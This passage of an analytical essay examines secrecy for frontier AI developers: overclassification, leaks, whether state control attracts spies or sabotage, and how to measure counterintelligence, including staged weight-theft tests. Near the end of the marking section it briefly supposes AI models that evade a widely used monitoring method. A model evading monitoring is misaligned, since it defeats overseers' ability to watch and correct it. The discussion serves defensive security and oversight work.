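Classification guides tell employees what to mark as classified, but many are poor. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found fault with eight of the nine guides it examined. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. The Pentagon is introducing a system to help handle its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to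 improve classified information handling* (2026). Software can prevent careless errors, but if it follows a vague guide, it may repeat the guide's mistakes faster.

### How much is overclassified?

Nobody knows what share of classified information is overclassified. The best-known estimates come from a 2004 hearing chaired by Christopher Shays, who asked the witnesses whether the share was closer to 10 percent or 90 percent. Two later counts give a different kind of evidence.

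| Source | Estimate or result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Carol Haave, Pentagon | About half | Impression |
| William Leonard, head of ISOO | More than half | Judgment, based partly on appeals he had seen |
| William Crowell, former deputy director of the NSA | At first, 10 percent or less for advanced technology and about 20 percent for intelligence sources and methods; more as secrets age | Impression |
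| Christopher Shays | Closer to 90 percent | Documents and briefings he had seen |
| Formal challenges to markings, 2017 | 8 percent overturned at least in part | Count of 721 challenges |
| Appeals for declassification, 2024 | 79 percent of documents released at least in part | Count of 33 documents |

Haave first said she didn't know. When Shays pressed her, she replied, "How about if I say 50/50?" The following year, the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that campaigns for openness, testified that she had "confessed" that half of the Pentagon's information was overclassified. Leonard had better grounds for his answer, but he also counted as overclassified information that met the rules for classification but that he thought wasn't worth keeping secret.

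The two counts differ so much because neither is a random sample. Formal challenges come from people with authorized access, few of whom file one. The six largest intelligence agencies reported only three challenges in 2017. The appeals mostly concern old documents, such as records on Laos from 1961, which may have been correctly classified when they were new.

Crowell's answer is the most relevant to AI because he distinguished technology from other secrets. He said officials usually classify technology correctly at first but then keep it classified for too long.

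Better data may not arrive soon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, says that 2017 was the last year with government-wide counts of classification decisions. ISOO stopped reporting them because the agencies' data was poor. Its inspectors still check samples, and in fiscal year 2024 they found errors in 34 percent of 161 documents. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so that figure does not measure overclassification.

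The Information Security Oversight Office put the government's cost of protecting classified information at $18.39 billion in 2017, plus $1.49 billion for private companies. The Moynihan Commission's total for 1995 was about $5.6 billion, but that excluded the CIA and isn't adjusted for inflation. These sums cover all classified information, including information that deserves protection, so they don't show how much overclassification costs. They are also unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not tell whether spending or accounting had changed.

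### "When everything is classified"

In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified." Careless and cynical people would disregard such a system, he argued, and others would use it to protect or promote themselves. He thought secrecy could last only if the system remained credible.

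The simplest argument is that money an agency spends on guards, safes and investigations for trivial documents is not available to protect important ones. A Pentagon committee concluded in 1956 that the classification system was "so overloaded" that protection of real secrets had suffered. The Moynihan Commission similarly concluded in 1997 that the government could protect secrets better by having fewer of them, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997). Congress and the agencies never adopted most of the commission's recommendations, as the National Security Archive's director complained in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious* (Blanton, 2016).

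Overclassification also forces agencies to clear more people, because staff can't do ordinary work without access to classified files. Haave said in 2004 that the Defense Department had about two million cleared personnel. If each reader of a secret had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 0.5 percent with 50 readers and about 39 percent with 5,000.

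But clearing more people doesn't have to give every secret more readers. An agency can keep its most important files in a compartment that only 50 people may enter, however many others hold clearances. The danger arises when trivial and important files carry the same marking and sit on the same network, so nothing identifies the files that need extra protection.

Stewart's point about respect for the rules is harder to test, but research on computer security offers some indirect support. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues at Brigham Young University scanned people's brains while showing them software warnings, and found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. Employees who see "Secret" on every page might also stop noticing it, though ignoring a label is very different from giving the document to a spy.

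### Manning and the embassy cables

Chelsea Manning's leak is the usual example of too many people having access to too much information. After September 2001, agencies came under pressure to share more because they had failed to combine what each knew about the hijackers. The State Department made many embassy cables available through a database on the military's Secret-level network, which hundreds of thousands of people could use.

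Manning's job in Iraq was to analyze threats there, but the database held cables from embassies around the world. In the spring of 2010 she used an automated program to download about 250,000 of them, copied them to a disc and later sent them to WikiLeaks.

The Manning case is strong evidence of the danger of having too many readers, but weaker evidence of harm from overclassification, since more than half of the cables were unclassified and only about 6 percent were Secret. Overclassification may still have contributed indirectly. When agencies classify too much, people who need the information can't get it through ordinary channels, and one remedy is to open the secret network to more of them. At the 2004 hearing, Shays and several witnesses wanted a "need to share" to replace or balance the need-to-know rule. Crowell also recommended software to track how readers used documents and to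 make their access expire. The military gave Manning access without effective controls of that kind.

### Does overclassification cause leaks?

There is no direct evidence that classifying too much weakens protection. To test this, researchers would have to compare losses at offices that classify widely with losses at similar offices that classify narrowly. No public study has done this, and many of the losses would be unknown anyway.

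Trends in the number of classification decisions don't settle whether classifying too much weakens protection. Officials made 158,788 original classification decisions in 1997, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, but only 39,240 in 2016, according to the National Archives. The losses by Manning, Snowden and the CIA's hacking unit all came in the later part of that period, when officials were creating fewer new secrets. Yet the reported total of classification decisions rose from about 14 million in 2003 to 55 million in 2016, partly because agencies began counting emails and other electronic records. Someone could therefore blame overclassification for the losses or dismiss the idea, depending on which count they used. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) also warned that such counts treat a trivial technical detail and a very important secret alike.

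Individual cases offer the theory only limited support. The CIA's hacking tools and the Navy's reactor designs were real secrets, and the people who took them exploited weak controls. Jack Teixeira's case fits Stewart's warning about carelessness better, because people in his unit thought a login entitled them to read anything. But nobody has shown that excessive marking caused that attitude.

There is therefore a much stronger case that giving too many people access endangers a secret than that classifying too much does. Overclassification matters most when it leads to more people having access or diverts money and attention from protecting important secrets.

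### Useful leaks and revealing fragments

Some leaks may not be failures of secrecy. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen argued that presidents condemn leaks but rarely prosecute them because tolerating leaks is useful to the government. Officials sometimes want to give reporters information without taking responsibility for it. If the government punished every unauthorized leak, readers and foreign governments would know that any remaining anonymous disclosures had official approval. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy had already noted the view that senior officials' anonymous leaks had become "an important tool of governing."

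If Pozen is right, frequent leaks to reporters are weak evidence of whether a state can keep the secrets it cares about most. But his argument is about officials who talk to the press. A government gains nothing by tolerating spies, and no developer would want its weights to leak just to give its executives more freedom to disclose information unofficially.

Defenders of broad marking also argue that facts that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when someone combines them, as Howard Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. A chip order, a job advertisement and a researcher's remark about training data might together show a rival how a developer built its model. But almost any fact could belong to some mosaic, so the theory can justify marking everything. The theory is more convincing when an official can name the secret that the combined facts would expose.

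### What should an AI developer mark?

Weights are easy to single out for special marking. A narrow rule would cover the finished weights, their backups, compressed copies and retrained versions, and the encryption keys. It should also cover detailed plans of the defenses, such as which alarms monitor the storage system, because these would help a thief reach the files. Everyone who handled this material would know it needed special care.

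This rule would leave out code and research notes, which contain most algorithmic insights. Hundreds of researchers may need that material every day, so marking it all would bring most of the staff under the clearance rules. In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz warned that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good" by stifling criticism and review.

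A developer could instead restrict a short list of its most valuable methods and let the restriction expire after a year or two. At the pace of algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, two-year-old methods need about eight times as much computing power as current ones to get the same result. Government classification can last much longer. In 2017, officials set a limit of ten years or less on only 66 percent of their original classification decisions.

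Developers should separate the test results that need protection from those they can publish. If a test of a model's dangerous abilities produces working instructions for a weapon, the developer should restrict access to the instructions but can usually publish the overall result. Similarly, if a test reveals a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer could keep the method secret until it has fixed the problem.

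Most other safety findings are more useful when people share them. Shays told the 2004 hearing about a classified Pentagon study that found 40 percent of the military's chemical masks leaked. The army disputed the result for six years, while soldiers wore the masks without knowing about the finding. If one AI developer found that its models could evade a widely used monitoring method, every other company relying on that method would need to know.

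Companies have their own reasons to mark too much information as secret. A cautious lawyer may want a label on every document to strengthen a future trade-secret case, and a secrecy rule could give executives an excuse to withhold embarrassing test results. The Knight Institute proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and rewards for employees who successfully challenge markings. A developer could adopt both ideas without the government's help.

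## Does declaring a technology a national asset attract more spies?

When a government puts a company's model under state protection, it shows foreign intelligence services that it thinks the model is worth protecting. Critics of state control argue that this would attract more and better spies, perhaps enough to cancel out the added security. A single national project would also bring together weights, researchers and algorithmic insights that are now spread across several companies. If a foreign government saw the project as a rival state's program rather than a business, it might try sabotage as well as theft.

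Governments treat spying on companies differently from spying on other governments, at least on paper. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies' benefit. The agreement did not cover spying on governments and armed forces, which both countries regard as normal. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement, so being private may not protect a company much. But a government that took over a developer could no longer complain that spies were stealing commercial secrets.

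### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best historical example is Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who correctly inferred that the United States had a secret nuclear weapons program because American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. In 1940 Flyorov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Soviet nuclear research largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, could not persuade his colleagues or officials to resume it. After he noticed the missing papers, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge that the Soviet Union start its own program.

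Anyone who followed American science could have noticed that scientists were publishing less. During the war, TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

Flyorov's letter may not have changed much, because Moscow already had better information. Even before the invasion, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had argued for military work on atomic energy, citing research mostly published abroad. In October 1941 Soviet intelligence obtained the Maud Report, the British study that found a bomb feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, who later spied at Bletchley Park.

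At first Moscow did nothing with the report. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, German troops were approaching the city, and Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trick to draw the country into an expensive dead end. Then news of German work on a bomb reached Stalin by another route, and on September 28, 1942, he signed an order to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British project, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that it was unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, traces the Kremlin's growing interest to the intelligence reports.

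Even then the Soviet project stayed small. Holloway estimated in his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that about 1,000 people or fewer were working on it in early 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash program only after Hiroshima, when the United States had shown the world that the bomb worked.

Flyorov's inference is therefore good evidence that a sudden silence can expose a secret project, but it doesn't do much to show that secrecy attracts spies. He wrote to ask for a research program, and Soviet spies had already obtained the Maud Report six months earlier. A state AI project would be at least as easy to notice, since well-known researchers would stop publishing and changing jobs, and someone would have to buy the chips and electricity. But the frontier developers have already gone fairly quiet. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method when it released the model in 2023, and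 foreign intelligence services hardly need to rely on such silence to work out that a company selling a model like that has something worth stealing.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the piece as a rough research note.

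A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and probably better access to government help. Forethought therefore expects the merged project's weights to be harder to steal, other things being equal.

But a merged project could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, before its defenses were ready. It could also grow so large, with so many employees and buildings, that it had more weak points than the separate companies combined. And the government could provide strong security to several companies without merging them, or require them to pay for it. Forethought concludes that it is unclear whether a merger would make theft more or less likely.

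The paper argues that merging American projects would be more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Better security would put the weights beyond the reach of many criminal groups and smaller states, whatever their motives. China has far more resources, and a merged American project would give it a stronger reason to use them. This seems right, and it is awkward for supporters of state control because they usually cite China as the reason for state control.

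Forethought offers no data on how much harder a rival would try. Part of the increase would come because a merged project with more chips could build a better model, though any company with an equally good model would attract that extra attention too. The rest would come from the signal that the United States had committed itself to the race. Classifying the weights of several companies would send some of that signal even if the companies remained competitors.

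### Sabotage between rivals

A rival that can't steal a model might try to stop its owner from finishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue that great powers will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, describe how such a conflict could escalate. The rival would start by spying on a developer's staff, devices and internal messages. It could then steal the weights or secretly damage a training run, perhaps by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might not recognize an attack. The rival could move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

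They think a government project in the desert would be especially exposed, because satellites could easily find it and missiles could destroy it. Burying the data center could triple or quintuple construction time and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program around 2010. But the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project in the 1940s. It considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but let China test a bomb in 1964. Evidently, states sometimes accept a rival's dangerous new weapon rather than risk a war. Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a frontier training run.

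The theory is also more about a project's purpose than its legal status. Other countries would have reason to be alarmed if the government announced that it was building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) to dominate them. They would have less reason if it only helped existing companies guard their weights, provided they believed that was all it was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to inspect one another's data centers, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot. Classification would make those inspections harder to arrange. They suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it was following the rules, but they call this speculative.

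Theft and sabotage also require different defenses. An offline backup lets a developer recover if an attacker deletes its weights, but it gives thieves another copy to steal. A foreign service that is secretly copying each new model has a reason not to sabotage the developer, because it would lose its supply of new models.

### Has the signal already been sent?

Defenders of state control can reply that foreign governments already know how valuable frontier AI is. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, a private intelligence firm, said spies now target the biggest technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider sells protection against such spying, so it benefits if companies believe this. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protected its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance."

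The US government has been just as open. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the job put Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

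As announced, the task force is more modest than its name suggests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) describes a group that reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Besides Clayton, its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They are supposed to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others. The announcement gave the task force no laboratory or models of its own. Days earlier, Trump said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

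Later that month, after the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, the FBI's director called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. In the Justice Department's press release about the arrest, Clayton said the case showed why the new task force was so important. But the task force can't have prompted the alleged bugging, because OpenAI believes the recorder was installed around September 28, almost a week before Trump's announcement.

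The US government's announcements have already revealed much of what classification would about the importance of frontier AI, without giving the companies the protection of a state project. This weakens the argument that classification would attract spies, because a foreign intelligence service that has read the announcements would learn little more from a Top Secret label.

An intelligence service that already spies on AI companies can still assign more people to the job. On RAND's scale, a state's top-priority operations have about ten times the people and up to a hundred times the money of its standard ones. Declaring a national project might lead China to give American AI companies top priority, but it could add little if they already have it, and no public evidence shows whether they do.

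### A toy model

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how extra attention from spies could cancel out better security.

Suppose spies make n independent attempts to steal a model's weights, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
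| Company | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| State protection, no extra attention | 5 | 3% | 14% |
| State protection, near break-even | 17 | 3% | 40% |
| State protection, four times the attempts | 20 | 3% | 46% |
| The same, with still better security | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| The same, with better attackers | 20 | 5% | 64% |

In this example, state protection cuts each attempt's chance of success by more than two-thirds. If spies still make five attempts, the risk of theft falls from 41 to 14 percent. If they make 20, it rises to 46 percent, slightly higher than it was at the company. The risk is the same as it was at the company if they make about 17 attempts, roughly three and a half times the original number.

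The last row shows why counting attempts is not enough. A state that cared more about the target would probably also send its best hackers and spend longer recruiting insiders, which would raise each attempt's chance of success.

Real attempts are also not independent of one another. Suppose every attack succeeds if the storage software has a particular flaw and fails if it doesn't, and there is a 3 percent chance the flaw exists. The chance of theft is then 3 percent, whether the spies try five times or 20. Attackers might also learn something from a failed attempt, or the attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

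Official status could also change how many insiders volunteer to spy. An AI researcher might object to a national project built for American dominance, as Theodore Hall objected to an American monopoly on the bomb. But others might be more loyal to their country than they had been to an employer.

The model also compares one company with one state project, but several companies have frontier models. If three companies each face five theft attempts, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is 79 percent. A single state project, where each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, would have to face about 52 attempts to reach the same risk. If the companies' models are about equally good, a rival needs to steal only one of them, so merging the companies could reduce the risk even if it attracted many more spies.

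With the same odds, saboteurs have about a 7 percent chance of disabling all three companies, but a 46 percent chance of disabling a single project that faces 20 attempts. A country therefore has a reason to merge its projects if it worries mainly about theft, and to keep several if it worries mainly about sabotage.

### How to measure the extra attention

The effect of official status is hard to isolate because governments tend to take over the technologies that spies would want anyway. The Manhattan Project attracted Soviet spies, but a private company building an atomic bomb would have attracted them too.

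A better test would follow two developers with similar models, only one of which gained official status. Both would count fake job applicants, suspicious approaches to staff and attempted break-ins for a year before the change and a year after. If the counts rose much more at the developer with official status, that status would be the likely reason. But only a handful of developers build frontier models, so one unusually active group of hackers could distort the result.

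Taiwan's list of national core technologies has nearly doubled since 2023, so researchers could compare attempts to steal each technology before and after it joined the list, using similar unlisted technologies as a control. But companies and prosecutors probably look harder for theft once a technology is listed, so they would find more cases even if spies had not changed their behavior.

The timing of attacks could help show whether spies respond to a model's capability or to its status as a national asset. Developers could check whether attacks increase after they release a stronger model or after the government makes an announcement about AI. But they could still misjudge the cause of a clear change. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese hackers were breaking into far fewer companies. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement between Obama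 and Xi that seemed to explain it.

The most direct evidence would be a foreign intelligence service's own instructions to its spies. The question would be largely settled if an informant showed that China's Ministry of State Security had shifted people or money to spying on a developer soon after the US government gave that developer official status, and had cited that decision as the reason. American agencies may already have such evidence about earlier technologies, but publishing it could expose the informant.

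## How can anyone tell whether counterintelligence works?

American agencies may know from an informant whether government announcements attract more Chinese spies. They would need similar luck to learn how many spies they miss. The FBI knows how many foreign agents it has caught, but it can't judge its performance without knowing how many it hasn't. An AI developer that relies on the FBI to find spies on its staff has the same problem, because it can't tell whether a year without a discovery was a year without a spy.

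### Why arrests are a poor guide

| What the public sees | If counterintelligence is working | If it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| More arrests | Agents are finding a larger share of the spies | There are more spies, and agents are missing most of them |
| Fewer arrests | Spies have given up or gone elsewhere | Spies are getting away with it |
| No known thefts | Nobody has stolen anything | Nobody has noticed the thefts |

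Suppose counterintelligence agents catch 10 of 20 spies one year and 15 of 60 the next. The public would see that arrests rose by half, but not that the share of spies caught fell from 50 to 25 percent.

Arrests also come late. Ames spied for nine years before the FBI caught him, and Hanssen for 22, with breaks. In 1996 the FBI arrested Robert Lipka for selling secrets he had taken as an Army clerk at the NSA in the mid-1960s, so his arrest was evidence about the NSA's security 30 years earlier. Even if an agency fixed all its problems today, arrests for earlier spying might continue for another decade.

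Some of the best counterintelligence work stays secret. An agency that identifies a spy may leave them in place and give them false information, which only works if nobody hears about it. MI5 did this with German spies in Britain during the Second World War, and the public got a full account only in 1972. Failures are more likely to become public, especially when newspapers publish the stolen documents.

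Even a complete list of spies would not show how many people counterintelligence had deterred, and no government will leave half its secrets unguarded for comparison.

### Estimating the spies nobody has found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish they can't see. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

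An agency with two separate ways of finding spies could try the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defectors name 40 spies and computer monitoring identifies 30, and that 12 people are on both lists. The defectors named 12 of the 30 spies that monitoring found, or 40 percent. If they also named 40 percent of all spies, there must be 100 in total. In general, the estimate is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of shared names:

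N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different people, so about 42 spies would still be at large.

This works only if every spy is equally likely to be on a given list. But some spies brag or spend too much, while others follow their training for decades. The next table shows how 50 careless spies and 250 careful ones would produce the same two lists.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
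|---|---|---|---|
| Spies at work | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Named by defectors | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by monitoring | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The agency would again estimate 100 spies when there were actually 300, and would think 42 remained at large instead of 242. The estimate is too low because both methods mostly find the same careless people, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The spies missing from the estimate are mostly the careful ones, whom a government should worry about most.

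The lists may not be independent either. If agents monitor people because defectors named them, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Arresting those people before monitoring can find them has the opposite effect. The estimate is also very sensitive when the numbers are small. With 6 shared names instead of 12, it would double to 200. No AI company has publicly identified enough spies on its staff to attempt the calculation.

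### What the other side's files showed

A better check is to read the other side's records. This has happened only a few times, usually because a state collapsed, an official defected or codebreakers got lucky.

Benson's *The Venona Story*, a history published by the NSA, dates the start of the American codebreaking project later named Venona to February 1, 1943. The Army wanted to read Soviet diplomatic cables, which Soviet clerks had enciphered with one-time pads. These sheets of random numbers make a message unbreakable if each sheet is used only once. Some had been used twice, and by 1946 the codebreakers could read parts of the traffic. Many of the cables turned out to be reports from Soviet intelligence officers.

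Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* uses decoded Soviet cables to count 349 US citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. American investigators never learned the real names of nearly 200 of them. The codebreakers had read only a fraction of the cables, so there were probably more such people. Of the people the cables clearly identified, Haynes and Klehr list only six whom prosecutors charged. Anyone who judged Soviet spying by the number of trials would have thought it was a small problem.

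The figure of 349 has weaknesses too. Covert ties could mean anything from handing over bomb designs to passing on gossip, and officers who wanted to impress Moscow could exaggerate how helpful a contact was. One person might also appear under two cover names.

The secrecy around Venona made it harder for the government to judge its counterintelligence. According to Haynes and Klehr, the Army's chief of staff, Omar Bradley, apparently decided not to tell President Truman about the codebreaking. Truman received the conclusions in FBI reports without learning where they came from, and he suspected the bureau of exaggerating for political reasons. The Soviets did know about the project by the late 1940s, because William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, had told them.

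Later material filled some of the gaps. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, got permission to take notes from the agency's files for a book. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) matches people in his notebooks with those in more than 3,000 cables. The cables mention an atomic source called Quantum, and Haynes and Klehr had guessed that he was a scientist of some standing. The notebooks identify him as Boris Podolsky, a physicist who had written a famous paper with Einstein. But the notebooks are one man's handwritten notes, and the Russian service chose which files he saw.

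Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly copied files for about 12 years and brought his notes to Britain in 1992. The notes exposed Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association who had spied for Moscow for more than 30 years and passed it atomic secrets. They also reportedly led the FBI to Lipka. Ordinary security measures in Britain and the United States had not produced enough evidence to charge either spy.

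The other side's records can also show that counterintelligence worked. After the war, British investigators used captured German files and interrogations to check whether MI5 had missed any German spies in Britain. They found hardly any. One of the few was Jan Willem Ter Braak, who lived in Cambridge for months before shooting himself in 1941.

These archives are good evidence about the services and periods they cover. They can't show how well American agencies perform against China today, and nobody outside China has a comparable set of files from the Ministry of State Security. Informants' reports can also mislead, because the other side may control the informant. Stasi officers liked to boast that they controlled most of the West's sources in East Germany, and one general put the share at about 90 percent.

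### What East Germany gained from its spies

The number of spies is a poor measure of how much damage they did. The best attempt to measure that damage is *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), which uses the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, to estimate how much stolen technology helped the East German economy.

The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch kept a database of the scientific and technical information its sources sent home. The 2017 working version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper describes 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, the source's registration number and keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM." The economists used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of the items concerned computers and electronics.

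They then compared the two Germanies' productivity, meaning how much each sector produced from a given amount of labor and equipment. They asked whether the gap narrowed more in a sector after the Stasi had received more information about it. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years / sector output) + other factors

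The other factors include the initial gap and patent applications, which stand in for each country's own research. The equation also accounts for lasting differences between sectors and for events that affected all sectors at once. If ρ is negative, more spying was followed by a smaller gap.

Glitz and Meyersson conclude that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The Washington think tank ITIF (2022) reports that a sector receiving one standard deviation more information from spies closed the productivity gap with West Germany by an extra 7.3 percentage points. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts East Germany's total gain from espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

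Spying might only have appeared to help, because the Stasi could have sent informants into industries that it expected to catch up anyway. To test this, the economists looked only at the flow of information they would have expected from informants already active in 1970, before later priorities could have influenced their recruitment. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. In a further check, Stasi information generally did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received it.

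The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size is less so. The 2017 version of the study implied that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been about 6 percent lower without spying, less than half the published figure. Patents are a rough substitute for research spending, and East German statistics are hard to compare with Western ones. The study also measures what East Germany gained, which may differ from what West German companies lost. It found no effect on West German productivity, perhaps because the two countries' companies rarely competed for the same customers.

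The most useful result for judging counterintelligence is that a few high-quality items produced most of the gain. The typical informant supplied only four items in total. Catching a hundred minor informants could therefore make less difference than stopping the one with the best access. Frontier weights would be an extreme case of a valuable item, since stealing them once could matter more than stealing thousands of memos.

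Spying helped East Germany most in sectors where it was already close to the West, probably because its engineers could make better use of what they received. China's AI companies are in a similar position today. But East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, so spying seems to have partly replaced their own research.

Glitz and Meyersson write that West Germany exposed very few of the industrial informants, and that most of those who stopped reporting had probably retired or changed jobs. This suggests that much espionage continued despite West German counterintelligence, although the study doesn't measure how much was prevented.

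### How the government grades itself

Congress created a national counterintelligence office in 2002, partly to check whether agencies were following a common strategy. Its successor is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Organizational Assessment* (2022) found that the strategy had no performance measures and did not set out what the work would cost or who was responsible for each part.

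Mike Orlando, then the center's acting director, told the committee that the center couldn't add these things because it had no authority over the agencies that would have to carry them out. The center sent each intelligence agency an annual survey of 59 questions and followed up with visits. But William Evanina, a former director, said that nobody was responsible for making agencies follow the strategy and that the center simply "trusts" them to. The 2002 law also required the office to survey how vulnerable the government and private companies were to foreign spies, but the center had not done so for about ten years.

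The center knew even less about how well companies protected themselves. Defense contractors must follow security rules that another agency enforces, and the center couldn't see the results. Most other companies weren't required to have a security program. Several people in and outside government told the committee they had never heard of the center.

Van Cleave (2022), the first head of the national counterintelligence office, told senators in *Statement for the Record* that, judging by its record, the office had failed to accomplish its principal goals. She has long wanted a stronger national office, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the committee reached similar conclusions after interviewing dozens of officials. The center's spokesperson told CyberScoop that the center appreciated the committee's recommendations and would stay in touch.

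The government has done better at setting standards for insider threats. After President Obama's 2011 order, agencies with access to classified information had to meet 26 minimum standards, and officials checked their progress. The committee credited these requirements and extra money with considerable improvements. But an agency can pass such checks by having a program, even if the program never catches anyone. Official approval doesn't prove that security is good either. The CIA had certified the network from which the Vault 7 files were stolen, even though the network had no software to record each user's activity.

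Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the agencies had fallen behind China, but they did not have a better measure. Without one, outsiders tend to judge by staff and money, which have recently been falling. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which includes the center, put a senior official on leave and was believed to have sent borrowed staff back to their home agencies (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). The center has relied partly on borrowed staff, so such cuts could weaken it.

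According to *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026), the FBI has also made deep cuts to its counterintelligence squads because President Trump and Kash Patel, the bureau's director, have focused on violent crime and immigration. Patel declared protecting American AI a top priority in the same month that the report appeared.

Fewer agents will probably catch fewer spies. But if arrests fall over the next few years, officials could just as easily say that spies have been deterred.

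### Tests with a known answer

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by staging its own thefts. Because it knows how many it staged, it can calculate what share its staff detected.

Airport security shows how misleading a count of catches can be. American airport screeners were finding more than 2,000 guns a year in the mid-2010s, but in 2015 news leaked that undercover government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past them in 67 of 70 attempts.

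To test its defenses against insiders, the developer would secretly ask a few employees with real access to try to copy a dummy file. The file could contain random numbers but be as large as the real weights and have the same protection. The developer would also hire a red team of hackers to try to steal the same file from outside. Only a few executives and lawyers would know about either test in advance.

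A handful of successes wouldn't prove much. If the true chance of missing a theft is p, the chance of catching n thefts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer can find the highest value of p that would still give it a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

| Staged thefts, all caught | The real miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

These limits apply only to thefts like the staged ones. A foreign intelligence service might use a method the testers never thought of, so the developer should vary the tests and have outsiders design some of them. The security team should not choose the tests it faces.

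The developer should record how long its staff take to stop each attempt. If copying the file takes 4.4 hours, stopping it within two hours leaves the thief with less than half of the file, but six hours is too late. A median can hide such failures, because a team that stops nine thefts within an hour and takes three days to stop the tenth has a median of an hour or less, even though it lost the weights once.

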